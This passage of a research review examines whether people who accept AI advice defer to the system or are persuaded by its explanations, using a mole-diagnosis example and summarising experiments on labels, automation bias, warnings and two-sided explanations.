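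The distinction between deferring to a system and being convinced by its reasons still matters to anyone investigating a mistake, however this debate is settled. A woman who accepts "melanoma" because the system produced it has deferred, whether she took its word or treated its output as an instrument reading. The debate does affect what would justify her. If the system can't give an assurance, only its record with moles can justify accepting its answer. Users may not see a chatbot as a tool to be judged by its record, because it feels like a conversation partner. Monti describes chatbots as "linguistic machines" that influence what people decide without being communicative agents.

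### Premises taken on trust

Someone who follows an argument usually takes some of its premises on trust. The woman can check only some of the steps that the explanation of the mole depends on.

| Step | What she would need to check it | What she relies on |
|---|---|---|
| The two halves of this mole don't match | The photo | Her own eyes, though the system told her where to look |
| Lopsided moles are usually melanomas | Figures on a large number of moles | The system's word |
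| Nothing else about this mole suggests that it is harmless | Knowledge of which other signs matter | The system's silence |
| So this mole is probably a melanoma | A moment's thought | Her own reasoning |

The explanation may not have stated the second step, because calling the shape "worrying" implies it. A layperson can't judge the second or third step, so both work as testimony even though they appear inside an argument. If she wouldn't have accepted the verdict alone, the reasons did convince her, but her belief still depends on the system's word because she took those two steps on trust.

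In the earlier example with Bayes' rule, the woman's estimate rose from 30% to 77% because she saw that the mole was lopsided and believed, wrongly, that a lopsided shape is eight times as common among melanomas as among harmless moles. If she got that figure from the explanation, the whole increase depended on a premise she took from the system.

The next day she learns that the system makes up medical statistics. The halves still don't match, but she no longer knows what the mismatch means, so she should return to about 30%. If she had read the figure in a hospital leaflet instead, it would be right for her to stay at 77%.

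This complicates the idea that people who were convinced by an argument will keep their belief when the system loses its credibility. A person can drop the belief because she never read the reasons, or because she followed them closely but took a premise on the system's word. Researchers could tell these cases apart by discrediting one part of the system at a time. This is realistic in the mole example, where an image classifier chose the label and a separate language model wrote the text. The table shows the expected response of each kind of reader, assuming that those who followed the argument also looked at the photo themselves.

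| What she learns afterwards | She accepted the verdict on trust | She followed the argument but borrowed the rule about lopsided moles | She followed the argument and had the rule from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier mislabels half of all harmless moles | Gives up the belief | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| The language model invented the rule about lopsided moles | Keeps it | Gives it up | Looks for the mistake in her other source |

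Everyone takes some premises from others. Even a dermatologist who rejects the explanation learned from teachers and journals how common lopsided moles are. Her advantage is that she learned it independently of the system, so an error in its text can contradict something she already believes, while the layperson has no prior belief for it to contradict.

### Changing the name on the message

If people rely on a source's word, the same message should persuade them more under a trusted name than under a distrusted one. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested this on 1,601 Americans in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. GPT-4o wrote one message supporting each of four policies, on geoengineering, drug imports, pay for college athletes and social media platforms' liability. The researchers chose issues on which few people have firm views, and edited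 the messages only to correct factual errors.

Each participant rated their support for one of the policies from 0 to 100, read the message and then rated their support again. Some saw a label attributing the message to an expert AI model, some saw one attributing it to a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label. Most people believed the labels (94.6% of those who saw the AI label and 89.3% of those who saw the human one).

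The messages moved people by 9.74 points on average. The effect was 1.04 points smaller with the AI label than with the human label (95% confidence interval from 2.89 points smaller to 0.80 larger). The effect with the AI label differed from the effect with no label by 0.11 points (interval −1.73 to 1.96). The labels also had no significant effect on how accurate people found the message or whether they intended to share it.

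The source may still have a small effect. When Gallegos and colleagues excluded people who hadn't believed the label, the gap between the AI and human labels grew to 1.82 points, just short of significance. Older people responded 3.13 points less favorably to the AI label than to the human one. The study was large enough to detect a difference of about 3 points but could have missed a smaller one. But even at the edge of the interval for the whole sample, replacing the human expert with an AI would have reduced the messages' average effect by only about 30%.

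The arguments may have persuaded people, but the results don't rule out deference to experts. Both labels claimed expertise, so people might have deferred equally to both labelled authors. The unlabelled messages count against this, because they were about as persuasive without claiming any expertise for their author. But readers may still have deferred to experts mentioned in the messages, since the researchers had told GPT-4o to use evidence and expert endorsement. To test this, researchers would have to vary those experts as well as the author.

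The policies also differ from a medical diagnosis. A reader can judge partly by her own values whether colleges should pay their athletes, but a layperson has little basis of her own for diagnosing a mole from a photo, so the message's stated source may matter more in the medical case.

The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes mixed results from other labelling experiments. In one, people judged arguments with an AI label significantly less persuasive than identical arguments with a human label, especially when the human was supposedly an expert. In another, people who learned that an AI had written some advice thought the source less competent but were just as willing to use the advice. So a label can lower people's opinion of a source without changing what they do with its message. Gallegos and colleagues similarly note that quality ratings of political messages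 don't necessarily track how much the messages change attitudes.

### Discrediting the source afterwards

A belief that depends only on a source's word should disappear when the source loses its credibility. But Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard found in 1975 that beliefs can outlive the evidence for them. They asked students to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, told them at random that they had done well or badly, and then revealed that they had made up this feedback. Students who had been told they did well still rated their ability higher than those who had been told they did badly.

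Craig Anderson, Lepper and Ross studied the role of explanations in two experiments published in 1980. Participants read case studies of one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter. For some participants, the cases suggested that people who take risks make better firefighters, and for others they suggested the opposite. Some also had to write down why this might be so. After the researchers told them that the cases were fictitious, participants still tended to believe in the connection they had read about, and writing an explanation seems to have strengthened this tendency.

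Someone who has worked out that a cautious firefighter will hesitate at a burning door still finds the idea plausible after learning that the firefighter never existed. Something similar could happen to the woman with the mole. She might accept the verdict only because the system gave it, then remember that the mole itched last summer and that an uncle had skin cancer. If she later learns that the system is unreliable, she still has those reasons and may keep the belief. A researcher might then conclude that the system's argument had persuaded her, when she had come up with the argument herself.

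If people still hold a belief after the system is discredited, something other than the system's word now supports it. That support may have come from the system's explanation or from the reader's own reasoning, so persistence is weaker evidence that the AI persuaded them than it first appears. Researchers could compare people who saw only the answer, people who read the system's explanation and people who wrote their own, then discredit the system for half of each group. If beliefs lasted longer among people who read the explanation than among those who saw only the answer, the explanation would have helped sustain them.

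We can't use the 1980 experiments to predict how that would turn out, because reading a ready-made explanation may have a weaker lasting effect than writing one. We can't use the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues either, because the correction in them combined a warning about the AI with a rebuttal of its claims.

### Leaving nothing to evaluate

Researchers can also ask questions whose answers readers have almost no way to judge. If people accept an answer anyway, they can hardly have weighed the reasons for it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) did something close to this in five experiments with 3,132 people, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*.

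Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or the animal on the bow of the pirate ship in *Asterix and Obelix*. They could always decline by leaving the box empty or writing "I don't know". Participants in the AI groups could also get an answer from a language model that was nearly always wrong about these details. After the first experiment, the researchers used three recorded answers to each question and showed one at random. In one, the team wore bright yellow shirts with black trim, but the correct answer is white and red. The answers contained many such details but almost nothing a reader could use as a reason to believe them.

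In the last three experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the final experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined without AI | Declined with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
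| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with the AI almost stopped admitting that they didn't know, and they gave far fewer right answers. Some must have abandoned answers they would otherwise have got right. In experiment 2, when no money was at stake, people without the AI rated their confidence at an average of 29.6 on a scale from 0 to 100, while those with it averaged 75.9.

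Most of them seem to have copied the answers they saw. Of the 18 recorded answers, one was right by the researchers' marking scheme, and another was partly right because it had the team in white, though with blue trim. Someone who copied every answer would have scored between 6% and 11%, and participants with the AI and no money at stake scored between 7% and 11%.

People were more careful in experiment 3, where money was at stake. They asked the AI about 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and they declined to answer more often. But they still answered far too often. Under the payment rule, answering made sense only when a person was more than 50% sure. The average participant without the AI would have lost about 3 cents over the six questions, and the average participant with it about 36 cents.

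Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. It looks more sensible from the participants' side, because they had no feedback and no way of knowing that the researchers had picked questions the model would get wrong. Three newer models answered most of the same questions correctly. Relying on an AI for questions about films is generally reasonable, but the experiments don't show whether people would rely on it as readily for questions about a mole on their skin.

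The cause is also less certain than the size of the effect. The researchers name three possibilities: people trust the AI, having an answer available makes it feel easier to commit to one, or fluent text suppresses the doubt that would normally make someone pause. The rise in confidence counts against the second as a full explanation, since people who typed an answer just because it was there would have had little reason to feel sure of it. The study can't separate trust from fluency, because every recorded answer was a fluent sentence or two from an AI. Researchers could test how much each contributes by showing some people only the word "yellow" and telling others that the full sentence came from another participant.

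## Remedies that target deference to the machine

If the woman with the mole accepts "melanoma" because an AI system gave the answer, a remedy can target her reliance on the system without changing the explanation. She could make her own diagnosis first, expect to defend her decision to someone, or learn how such systems go wrong. But if the explanation's description of the mole's shape and border convinces her, she would probably still accept the answer.

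The oldest of these remedies come from cockpit simulator studies, in which the aid gave no reasons that could have persuaded users. If the remedies don't work there, they are unlikely to work with a chatbot that explains its answers.

### Accountability

People who expect to answer for a decision have a motive to check the aid instead of leaving the responsibility to it. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) tested this idea on two groups of participants in a simulated cockpit. Participants who saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance were significantly less likely to show automation bias.

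It is hard to make people feel accountable if they don't already. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated flights and told some of them that they would be held accountable, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, but conscientious pilots probably do both anyway.

In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) found something similar in hiring. Participants chose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Some read beforehand that the system could make errors, and others read that they were responsible for the decision. Only the information about errors made people check more, and people who checked more chose more suitable applicants. But reading that you are responsible is a mild form of accountability, and having to defend the choice to a manager might have a stronger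 effect.

Explanations also let a doctor who must justify a diagnosis simply repeat the AI's reasons, much as most of the data analysts in Herdağdelen and colleagues' experiment repeated their agent's arguments. If the AI gave only an answer, she would have to find her own reasons and might notice that there aren't any.

### Training about the aid's errors

Training should work by getting people to give the aid's directives less weight and showing them when to check. In a second simulator experiment, Skitka tested this on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs and received six wrong directives. Students told that they could check directives against the other instruments followed 3.84 of the six on average (64%). Those told that they must check followed 3.31 (55%), which wasn't a significant improvement. A third group was also told to check, and learned that people tend to over-rely on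 such aids and what errors result. They followed 2.59 (43%), significantly fewer than either of the other groups.

Displaying the word "Verify" with every directive had no effect, and neither did adding a second crew member. Training also didn't reduce the number of events that students missed when the aid was silent. That makes some sense, because without a directive to prompt a check, they had to pay constant attention to catch the aid's failures.

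Training helped with pure deference, but the trained students still followed more than two in five wrong directives, even though they could have caught each one by glancing at a gauge or the map. The woman with the mole has no gauge to check. Training might prompt her to look at the photo again, but she would find that the mole really is lopsided.

### Thinking before seeing the advice

Doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt hasty judgements. Researchers call these cognitive forcing functions, and *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied them to AI advice. Someone who forms her own view before seeing the advice has something to compare it with, and she has to change her mind to accept advice that differs.

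The study's 199 participants looked at photos of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements and estimated how much carbohydrate each would save and how similar it would taste. For a quarter of the meals, the AI failed to identify the right ingredient and recommended replacing another. Some participants saw the advice at once. The three forcing designs made participants answer first, wait 30 seconds for the advice, or click a button to see it. Results for these designs didn't differ significantly, so the table combines them.

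| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forced thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forced thinking cut acceptance of wrong advice by 16 points but didn't improve overall accuracy. As Vasconcelos and colleagues point out, it also made people rely less on right advice. Judging by the table, when the AI was right, about 72% of people found the right ingredient with immediate advice and about 67% with forced thinking. On those rough figures, discernment rose from 8 points to 19, but the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the small loss on right advice nearly cancelled the large gain on wrong advice. With a less accurate AI, forced thinking would have improved overall accuracy.

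Everyone who saw advice also saw an explanation, so we can't tell from the experiment whether forcing made people trust the AI less or read more carefully. Buçinca and colleagues hoped for more careful reading. But the AI's mistake was visible on the plate, and anyone who had already spotted the rice would notice that the AI had missed it, whatever they thought of its explanation. Similarly, in the simulator, the evidence against the aid was on the screen. Forming a view first helps less on tasks where people are likely to get the answer wrong on their own.

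Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64). They also tended to do worst on the AI's errors with the designs they liked and trusted most, which is a problem for a company that wants people to use its product. Buçinca and colleagues warn that forcing mostly benefits people who enjoy effortful thinking. That was true of the full task, which included choosing the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised those people's success from 2% to 11%, and other people's from 3% to 6%. For finding the ingredient alone, the two groups gained similar amounts, from 8% to 29% for those who enjoy effortful thinking and from 9% to 26% for the others.

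Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing methods did not reduce the influence of AI recommendations on psychiatric judgements of who might become violent. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give to language models, cites work in which forcing may have worsened automation bias.

The best evidence that answering first has limits comes from Jones and colleagues, whose students all committed to an answer before hearing from the AI. A conversation with it still overturned many of their most confident answers. More students might have switched without that commitment, but the AI's text clearly still had a large effect. In the mole study, too, diagnosing first made almost no difference to final accuracy.

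### Withholding the answer

A system can also withhold its answers to some questions, usually because those answers are likely to be wrong. Withholding them may also change how people treat the answers they do get.

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had 455 people make eight personal-finance decisions, choosing first and then revising each choice. One group received advice every time. The other was told that the AI gave advice only when it would help, and saw "No advice available" on two randomly chosen decisions. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions. Among people who rated their financial skills highly, the earlier absence of advice raised acceptance of this later advice from 38% to 53%. Among the rest, acceptance fell from 73% to 68%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

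Wolczynski and colleagues think that silence spared the self-rated experts the effort of repeatedly reconciling the AI's view with their own. But on the two decisions where one group got silence, the other got a recommendation for an alternative even if their choice was already good. This may have annoyed people who thought they knew the subject, and so affected the comparison. All the advice was sound, so nobody knows whether silence would also make people accept more wrong answers. It might, since advice seems more credible when it comes from a system that supposedly gives it only when it can help.

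Another approach is to give people the reasons without the answer. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested this and two other remedies on 400 people. Each person answered two hard LSAT reasoning questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars, then read GPT-4o's advice and answered again. The advice was right half the time on the LSAT questions. One group got ordinary advice with an explanation. A second got reasons for an option without being told which one. A third saw a disclaimer after the advice, and a fourth saw highlighting on words the model had generated with low confidence.

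The table covers LSAT answers where the person had first disagreed with the AI.

| Form of advice | Switched to right answer | Switched to wrong answer | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Answer left out | 58% | 37% | 21 points |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Unsure words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |

When the AI's answer was left out, people couldn't copy it without reading the argument. Even so, 37% chose the wrong option the argument supported, down from 56% when the answer was shown. Some were presumably convinced, while others may have worked out which option the AI favoured and deferred to it. The drop is just as ambiguous, because some people may not have bothered to work out the AI's answer.

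That seems to have happened with the jars, where leaving out the answer meant omitting the last step of the calculation. If any movement towards the AI's number counts as following it, people followed helpful advice 67% of the time instead of 91%, and unhelpful advice 57% instead of 85%. They also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they had taken for their own estimate.

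### Disclaimers

A disclaimer is meant to remind readers that the system can be wrong just before they act on its answer. It is easy to add and takes almost no time to read. Bo and colleagues compared it with more elaborate remedies on LSAT questions, and only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio of right advice followed to wrong advice followed.

The evidence for this success is weak. The researchers tested that ratio 12 times, across three remedies, two tasks and several definitions of following advice, and only this one result was significant (p = 0.04). Even if no remedy worked, 12 tests would fairly often produce at least one such result. The disclaimer didn't improve the ratio on the jar task, and no remedy significantly changed people's final accuracy on either task.

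The disclaimer also gave a slightly odd reason for verifying the model's advice, "I may not have complete information about your context", since an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it. If the disclaimer helped, it probably worked as a general reminder to be careful. Bo and colleagues expect such reminders to wear off as people get used to them, and the small warning icon in Liao and Sundar's experiment didn't lower trust even when people first saw it.

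All three remedies made people rate the advice as less helpful. People also didn't know when they had made a mistake. Across the LSAT conditions, their confidence rose more after they followed wrong advice or rejected correct advice than after they judged the advice correctly.

### A warning that the AI may want to persuade

The most striking result for this kind of remedy comes from politics, where the AI had plenty of arguments. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants gave their views on a political topic before and after talking with a language model for at least three exchanges. The researchers instructed the model to change participants' minds, usually by arguing against their starting position.

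Before the conversation, some participants read a short warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and may present only one side of an issue. It also said that the models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate.

In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The warning reduced the shift in their views by 1.81 points on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 2.89). In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 issues, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty, with Grok 4.5. The warning reduced the shift by 3.23 points, just short of statistical significance. Another group also learned which side the AI would take, which they would have discovered from its first message anyway. For them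 the reduction was 3.50 points, practically the same.

Combining the experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings cut persuasion by 48% (interval 37% to 60%), but the size of the effect is less certain than that figure suggests. Without a warning, views shifted by 8.42 points on average, and the combined reduction was 2.06 points, only about a quarter as much. The two results are compatible because Orchinik and Rand calculated a percentage for each topic and style of argument before averaging, and because the 8.42 is very uncertain (0.50 to 16.34).

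The true share could also be higher. People who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, and since the AI mostly argued against their starting view, this drift looks like persuasion. No warning could prevent the drift, so if it made up part of the shift, the warning removed a larger share of the real persuasion than of the total shift.

Whatever its exact size, the result suggests that part of the persuasion depended on trust in the AI, not only on the merits of its arguments. The general warning didn't mention housing or the death penalty, and the model's instructions were the same with and without it. This fits the earlier point about borrowed premises. If the AI argues for denser housing by citing a city where rents fell after a building boom, a reader who can't check the claim can accept it only by trusting the AI, and the warning gives her a reason not to.

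The kind of trust the warning targeted matters. Labels that only identified the author as an AI barely changed how persuasive a message was. The warning instead described the author's possible aims. A reader can think a chatbot is highly competent and still doubt that it is presenting both sides.

But trust isn't the only possible explanation. Orchinik and Rand based the warning on research into how people resist once they recognise an attempt to persuade them. Warned participants may have looked harder for flaws and come up with counterarguments. The warning would then have changed how they dealt with the chatbot's reasons rather than how much they trusted it. They may also have talked to the chatbot differently and so heard different arguments. Or they may have been persuaded but hidden it to avoid looking gullible. The first experiment partly guards against that by including a decision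 about a $100 donation, but this was only one of five measures.

Overall trust in generative AI is little help in deciding between these explanations. The warning lowered it by 0.83 points out of 100, which could be chance. Orchinik and Rand see this as a sign that the warning protected people without putting them off AI in general. People can go on trusting AI for most things while distrusting one chatbot's account of housing policy, so this result doesn't rule out trust as the explanation.

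An experiment could test whether the warning makes people doubt the AI or think harder about its arguments by giving the warning before different kinds of argument. If people doubt the AI, the warning should mostly reduce their belief in claims they have to take on its word, and have little effect on points they can verify on the spot. If they think harder, it should reduce the persuasiveness of weak arguments more than that of strong ones, regardless of who supplies the premises. Orchinik and Rand found no significant variation in the warning's effect across topics and styles of argument, but they hadn't designed the topics and styles to test this.

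A warning could weaken the woman's belief about her mole even if she had followed the argument carefully, as long as she got the rule about lopsided moles from the explanation. But the warning would need different wording, because the system that misread her mole had no motive beyond describing it.

Warnings may have less political persuasion to prevent in everyday chatbot use than in survey experiments. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment with 3,160 people, some of whom used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The chatbot had little effect on their views. Few users raise a particular political topic, whereas survey participants are paid to discuss one.

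The largest gap in the evidence is how the warning affects people's response to good advice. Orchinik and Rand's experiments used issues with reasonable arguments on both sides, so they couldn't test whether the warning made people reject right answers. A warning that halves the effect of every argument would also halve the effect of a chatbot's arguments against a conspiracy theory. Orchinik and Rand call for research on how to make people more discerning and not just more sceptical, but they haven't yet shown which of these their warning achieves.

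## Remedies that target the persuasive text

If the explanation convinced the woman that her mole was a melanoma, a remedy has to change what she reads. The developers could remove the explanation, add the case against the verdict, or give her the evidence without a verdict. They could also make the wording match the system's confidence, point out where the system contradicts itself, or list things for her to check.

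Most of these remedies should do little for someone who sees the word "melanoma" and stops reading.

| Remedy | If the text persuades people | If people defer to the bare answer |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the explanation | They accept fewer wrong answers | They accept as many as before |
| Argue for and against the answer | They reject more wrong answers, provided the case against is convincing | They skip both arguments |
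| Give evidence without a recommendation | They weigh the evidence, though a slanted selection can still mislead them | They can't copy an answer, but don't judge any better |
| Match the wording to the model's confidence | They doubt the answers the model is unsure of | They miss any doubt that appears only in the explanation |
| Expose inconsistencies | They notice when an argument is weak | They don't compare the conflicting statements |
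| List points to check | They find the false step | They ignore the list, or use it to confirm the answer |

### Removing the explanation

Removing the explanation should eliminate the harm it causes beyond that of the bare answer. In the mole study, the explanation caused less of the harm to laypeople than the bare answer did.

How much harm it does to remove an explanation depends on what the explanation was contributing. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, people were best at telling right predictions from wrong ones when they saw no explanation, so removing it would do little harm. On the law school admission questions that Cohen and colleagues used, removing it would do a great deal of harm. People who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% of the questions right, less than the 60% they would have got by copying every answer. With a language model's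 explanation they got 72.5%, and with an expert's explanation 55.5%.

### Arguing for and against the answer

An explanation that gives only the reasons for an answer tends to leave out information that would expose a mistake. The woman with the mole needed to know how many harmless moles are lopsided, and she might have learned that from a paragraph giving the reasons against melanoma.

A model may generate more arguments against its wrong answers than against its right ones. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) compared the words in language models' explanations with those that simpler, transparent classifiers relied on. When a model's prediction was wrong, its explanation contained more words that the classifier associated with a different answer.

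In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested two-sided text on maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. They recruited 125 high school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problems. Each participant judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

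One group saw only the answers. A second also saw the model's reasoning trace, which is the text it generates while working towards an answer. A third saw a summary of the trace. A fourth read an explanation that another model had written afterwards to defend the answer. The fifth read up to 250 words on why the answer might be right and up to 250 on why it might be wrong.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discernment |
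|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

In Palod and colleagues' study, only the one-sided explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers. Every kind of text improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and the traces improved it as much as the two-sided explanations did. These results don't fully support the paper's conclusions that traces and one-sided explanations make people accept more answers whether they are right or wrong, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell the difference.

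Two-sided explanations produced the lowest acceptance of wrong answers. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the drop from 54.2% to 46.9% could easily be due to chance, as could the increase in discernment. The two-sided text could also be twice as long as the one-sided explanation, which may have made people spend more time on each problem.

The traces seem to have worked partly because they were hard to follow. On 56.5% of problems, participants said the trace helped them understand how the model had reached its answer, and they accepted 86.7% of those answers. On the other problems, they accepted 35.6% of answers and judged correctly more often (66.7% against 55.8%). Confusion may have made participants usefully cautious, an effect that would be lost if the model wrote more clearly.

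Two-sided explanations helped most when people thought they could solve the problem with more time. In those cases, people who saw two-sided explanations judged 64.0% of answers correctly, compared with 47.4% for people who saw only the answer. When people said they already knew the solution, the two-sided group did worse (61.5% against 80.0%), though that comparison is probably based on few cases.

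### False balance and general scepticism

The main objection to two-sided text is that a model told to argue against an answer will produce objections even when the answer is right. Palod and colleagues give an example in which DeepSeek R1 had solved an integral correctly. The text arguing against its answer described how someone might mistake an even function for an odd one or forget a factor of one half. The model had made neither mistake, but a reader who can't solve the integral has no way of knowing that. If a mole is a melanoma, giving equal space to both sides could make a clear diagnosis look doubtful and delay treatment.

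Text that argues both sides might also just make people accept fewer answers, right or wrong. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found some evidence of this in *Confirmation bias*. In their first study, 192 people answered four two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could discuss each question with a language model whose own answer was right on three of the four. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both options.

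After the discussion, people who had read both arguments had roughly tripled the odds they gave to the model's answer, while people who hadn't read them had multiplied those odds by about five. The arguments didn't reliably reduce this shift toward the model's answer more when it was wrong than when it was right. Final accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without, which wasn't a significant improvement, and the probabilities people gave were less accurate with the arguments. The arguments helped on the questions the model got wrong, with no matching loss on the ones it got right, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison.

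Discernment can help distinguish better judgement from general scepticism, which would reduce acceptance of right and wrong answers alike. In the exam study, people who read two-sided text accepted right answers 6.3 percentage points less often than people who read one-sided text, but wrong answers 11.1 points less often. They accepted 57.3% of answers overall, the same share as people who saw no text, so they weren't more sceptical than that group.

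But discernment isn't a perfect measure, because it can change when people become readier to say yes without judging any better or worse. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgements, measures the two separately:

sensitivity = Z(right answers accepted) − Z(wrong answers accepted)

criterion = −½ × [Z(right answers accepted) + Z(wrong answers accepted)]

Z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Someone with higher sensitivity is better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and someone with a lower criterion needs less evidence to accept an answer.

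Suppose the woman accepts 69% of right answers and 31% of wrong ones. Her sensitivity is about 1, her criterion is 0 and her discernment is 38 points. If she becomes more trusting and accepts 84% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, her criterion falls to −0.5 and her discernment to 34 points. Her sensitivity is still about 1, so she can tell right answers from wrong ones as well as before.

The same calculation for the exam study gives a sensitivity of 0.16 for the answer alone, 0.44 for one-sided explanations, 0.54 for two-sided ones and 0.57 for traces. The criterion was about −0.2 for both the answer alone and two-sided explanations, and about −0.4 for one-sided explanations and traces. Compared with the answer alone, two-sided explanations were therefore associated with better judgement but no greater readiness to accept answers, while traces were associated with increases in both.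 This is the best argument for two-sided explanations in these data, but a much larger experiment is needed to confirm it.

### Giving evidence without a recommendation

A system can also leave the decision to the user. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) contrasts this approach, called "evaluative AI", with systems that "recommend and defend" an answer. Given a photo of a skin lesion, an evaluative system would rule out unlikely conditions and list the plausible ones, such as melanoma and basal cell carcinoma, with the evidence for and against each. Users have to put in more effort with this approach, and they may prefer a simple recommendation.

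In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) compared the two approaches with 290 people in the UK. Participants looked at sets of 16 words, some of them misleading, and decided whether a given theme was present. One group had no AI. Another could explore evidence and uncertainty from an AI that gave no recommendation. The other three groups received a recommendation alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring alternatives. The AI was right 70% of the time.

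Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups, but the criterion did. A lower criterion means people needed less evidence before saying the theme was present. A recommendation alone lowered the criterion by 0.19 compared with no AI, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Evidence without a recommendation made no significant difference. Decisions also took longer with evidence alone, at 48.5 seconds each compared with 28.9 with a recommendation alone.

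Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias" because it changes which errors people make but not how many. The shift isn't necessarily harmful, because their participants were already reluctant to say yes. Someone who is too reluctant to say yes when looking for melanoma will miss cancers.

An AI can also show evidence with its answer. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, people who saw source passages relied less on the AI than people who saw its explanations. But a keyword search picked the three paragraphs most similar to the AI's answer, so a wrong answer could bring up text that seemed to support it. The researchers suggest sending people to the full document when an answer is complex.

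In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied how people use easily accessible evidence. They showed 208 people eight claims, for example that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. An AI judged each claim true or false and stated how certain it was, but half of its verdicts were wrong. Participants could open two passages of evidence with a click, then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. Some saw an explanation of the verdict, some an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and some neither.

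| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 36% | 37 points |
| Of the verdict | 76% | 39% | 37 points |
| Of the uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 39 points |

The differences between groups weren't significant. Warren and colleagues suggest that explanations don't necessarily cause overreliance when people can check the evidence. That is plausible, but every group had both the evidence and a verdict, so the experiment can't show what the evidence contributed or what would happen if people had evidence instead of a recommendation.

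The explanations replaced some of the checking. Of the people without an explanation, 83% opened every passage, compared with 55% to 57% of those with one. Trust in the AI correlated negatively with how often people used the evidence (−0.29) and positively with how often they used the explanations (0.26). The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* includes the same experiment and adds that people followed the AI 50% of the time when they used the evidence and 64% when they didn't.

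People may have turned to the evidence more often when a verdict already looked wrong, so the evidence may not have been what made them more critical. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Others, however, said that they lost trust when the verdict contradicted the evidence.

### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

If a model gives a mole only a 60% chance of being a melanoma, its explanation could use "possibly" instead of "clearly". *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a way to adjust the wording after the model has written its answer. The researchers collected phrases ranging from "I have no idea" to expressions of near certainty. Three language models then rated each phrase from 0 to 100 for how confident it sounds, using human ratings as a guide. The system can use these ratings to choose wording that fits a given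 level of confidence.

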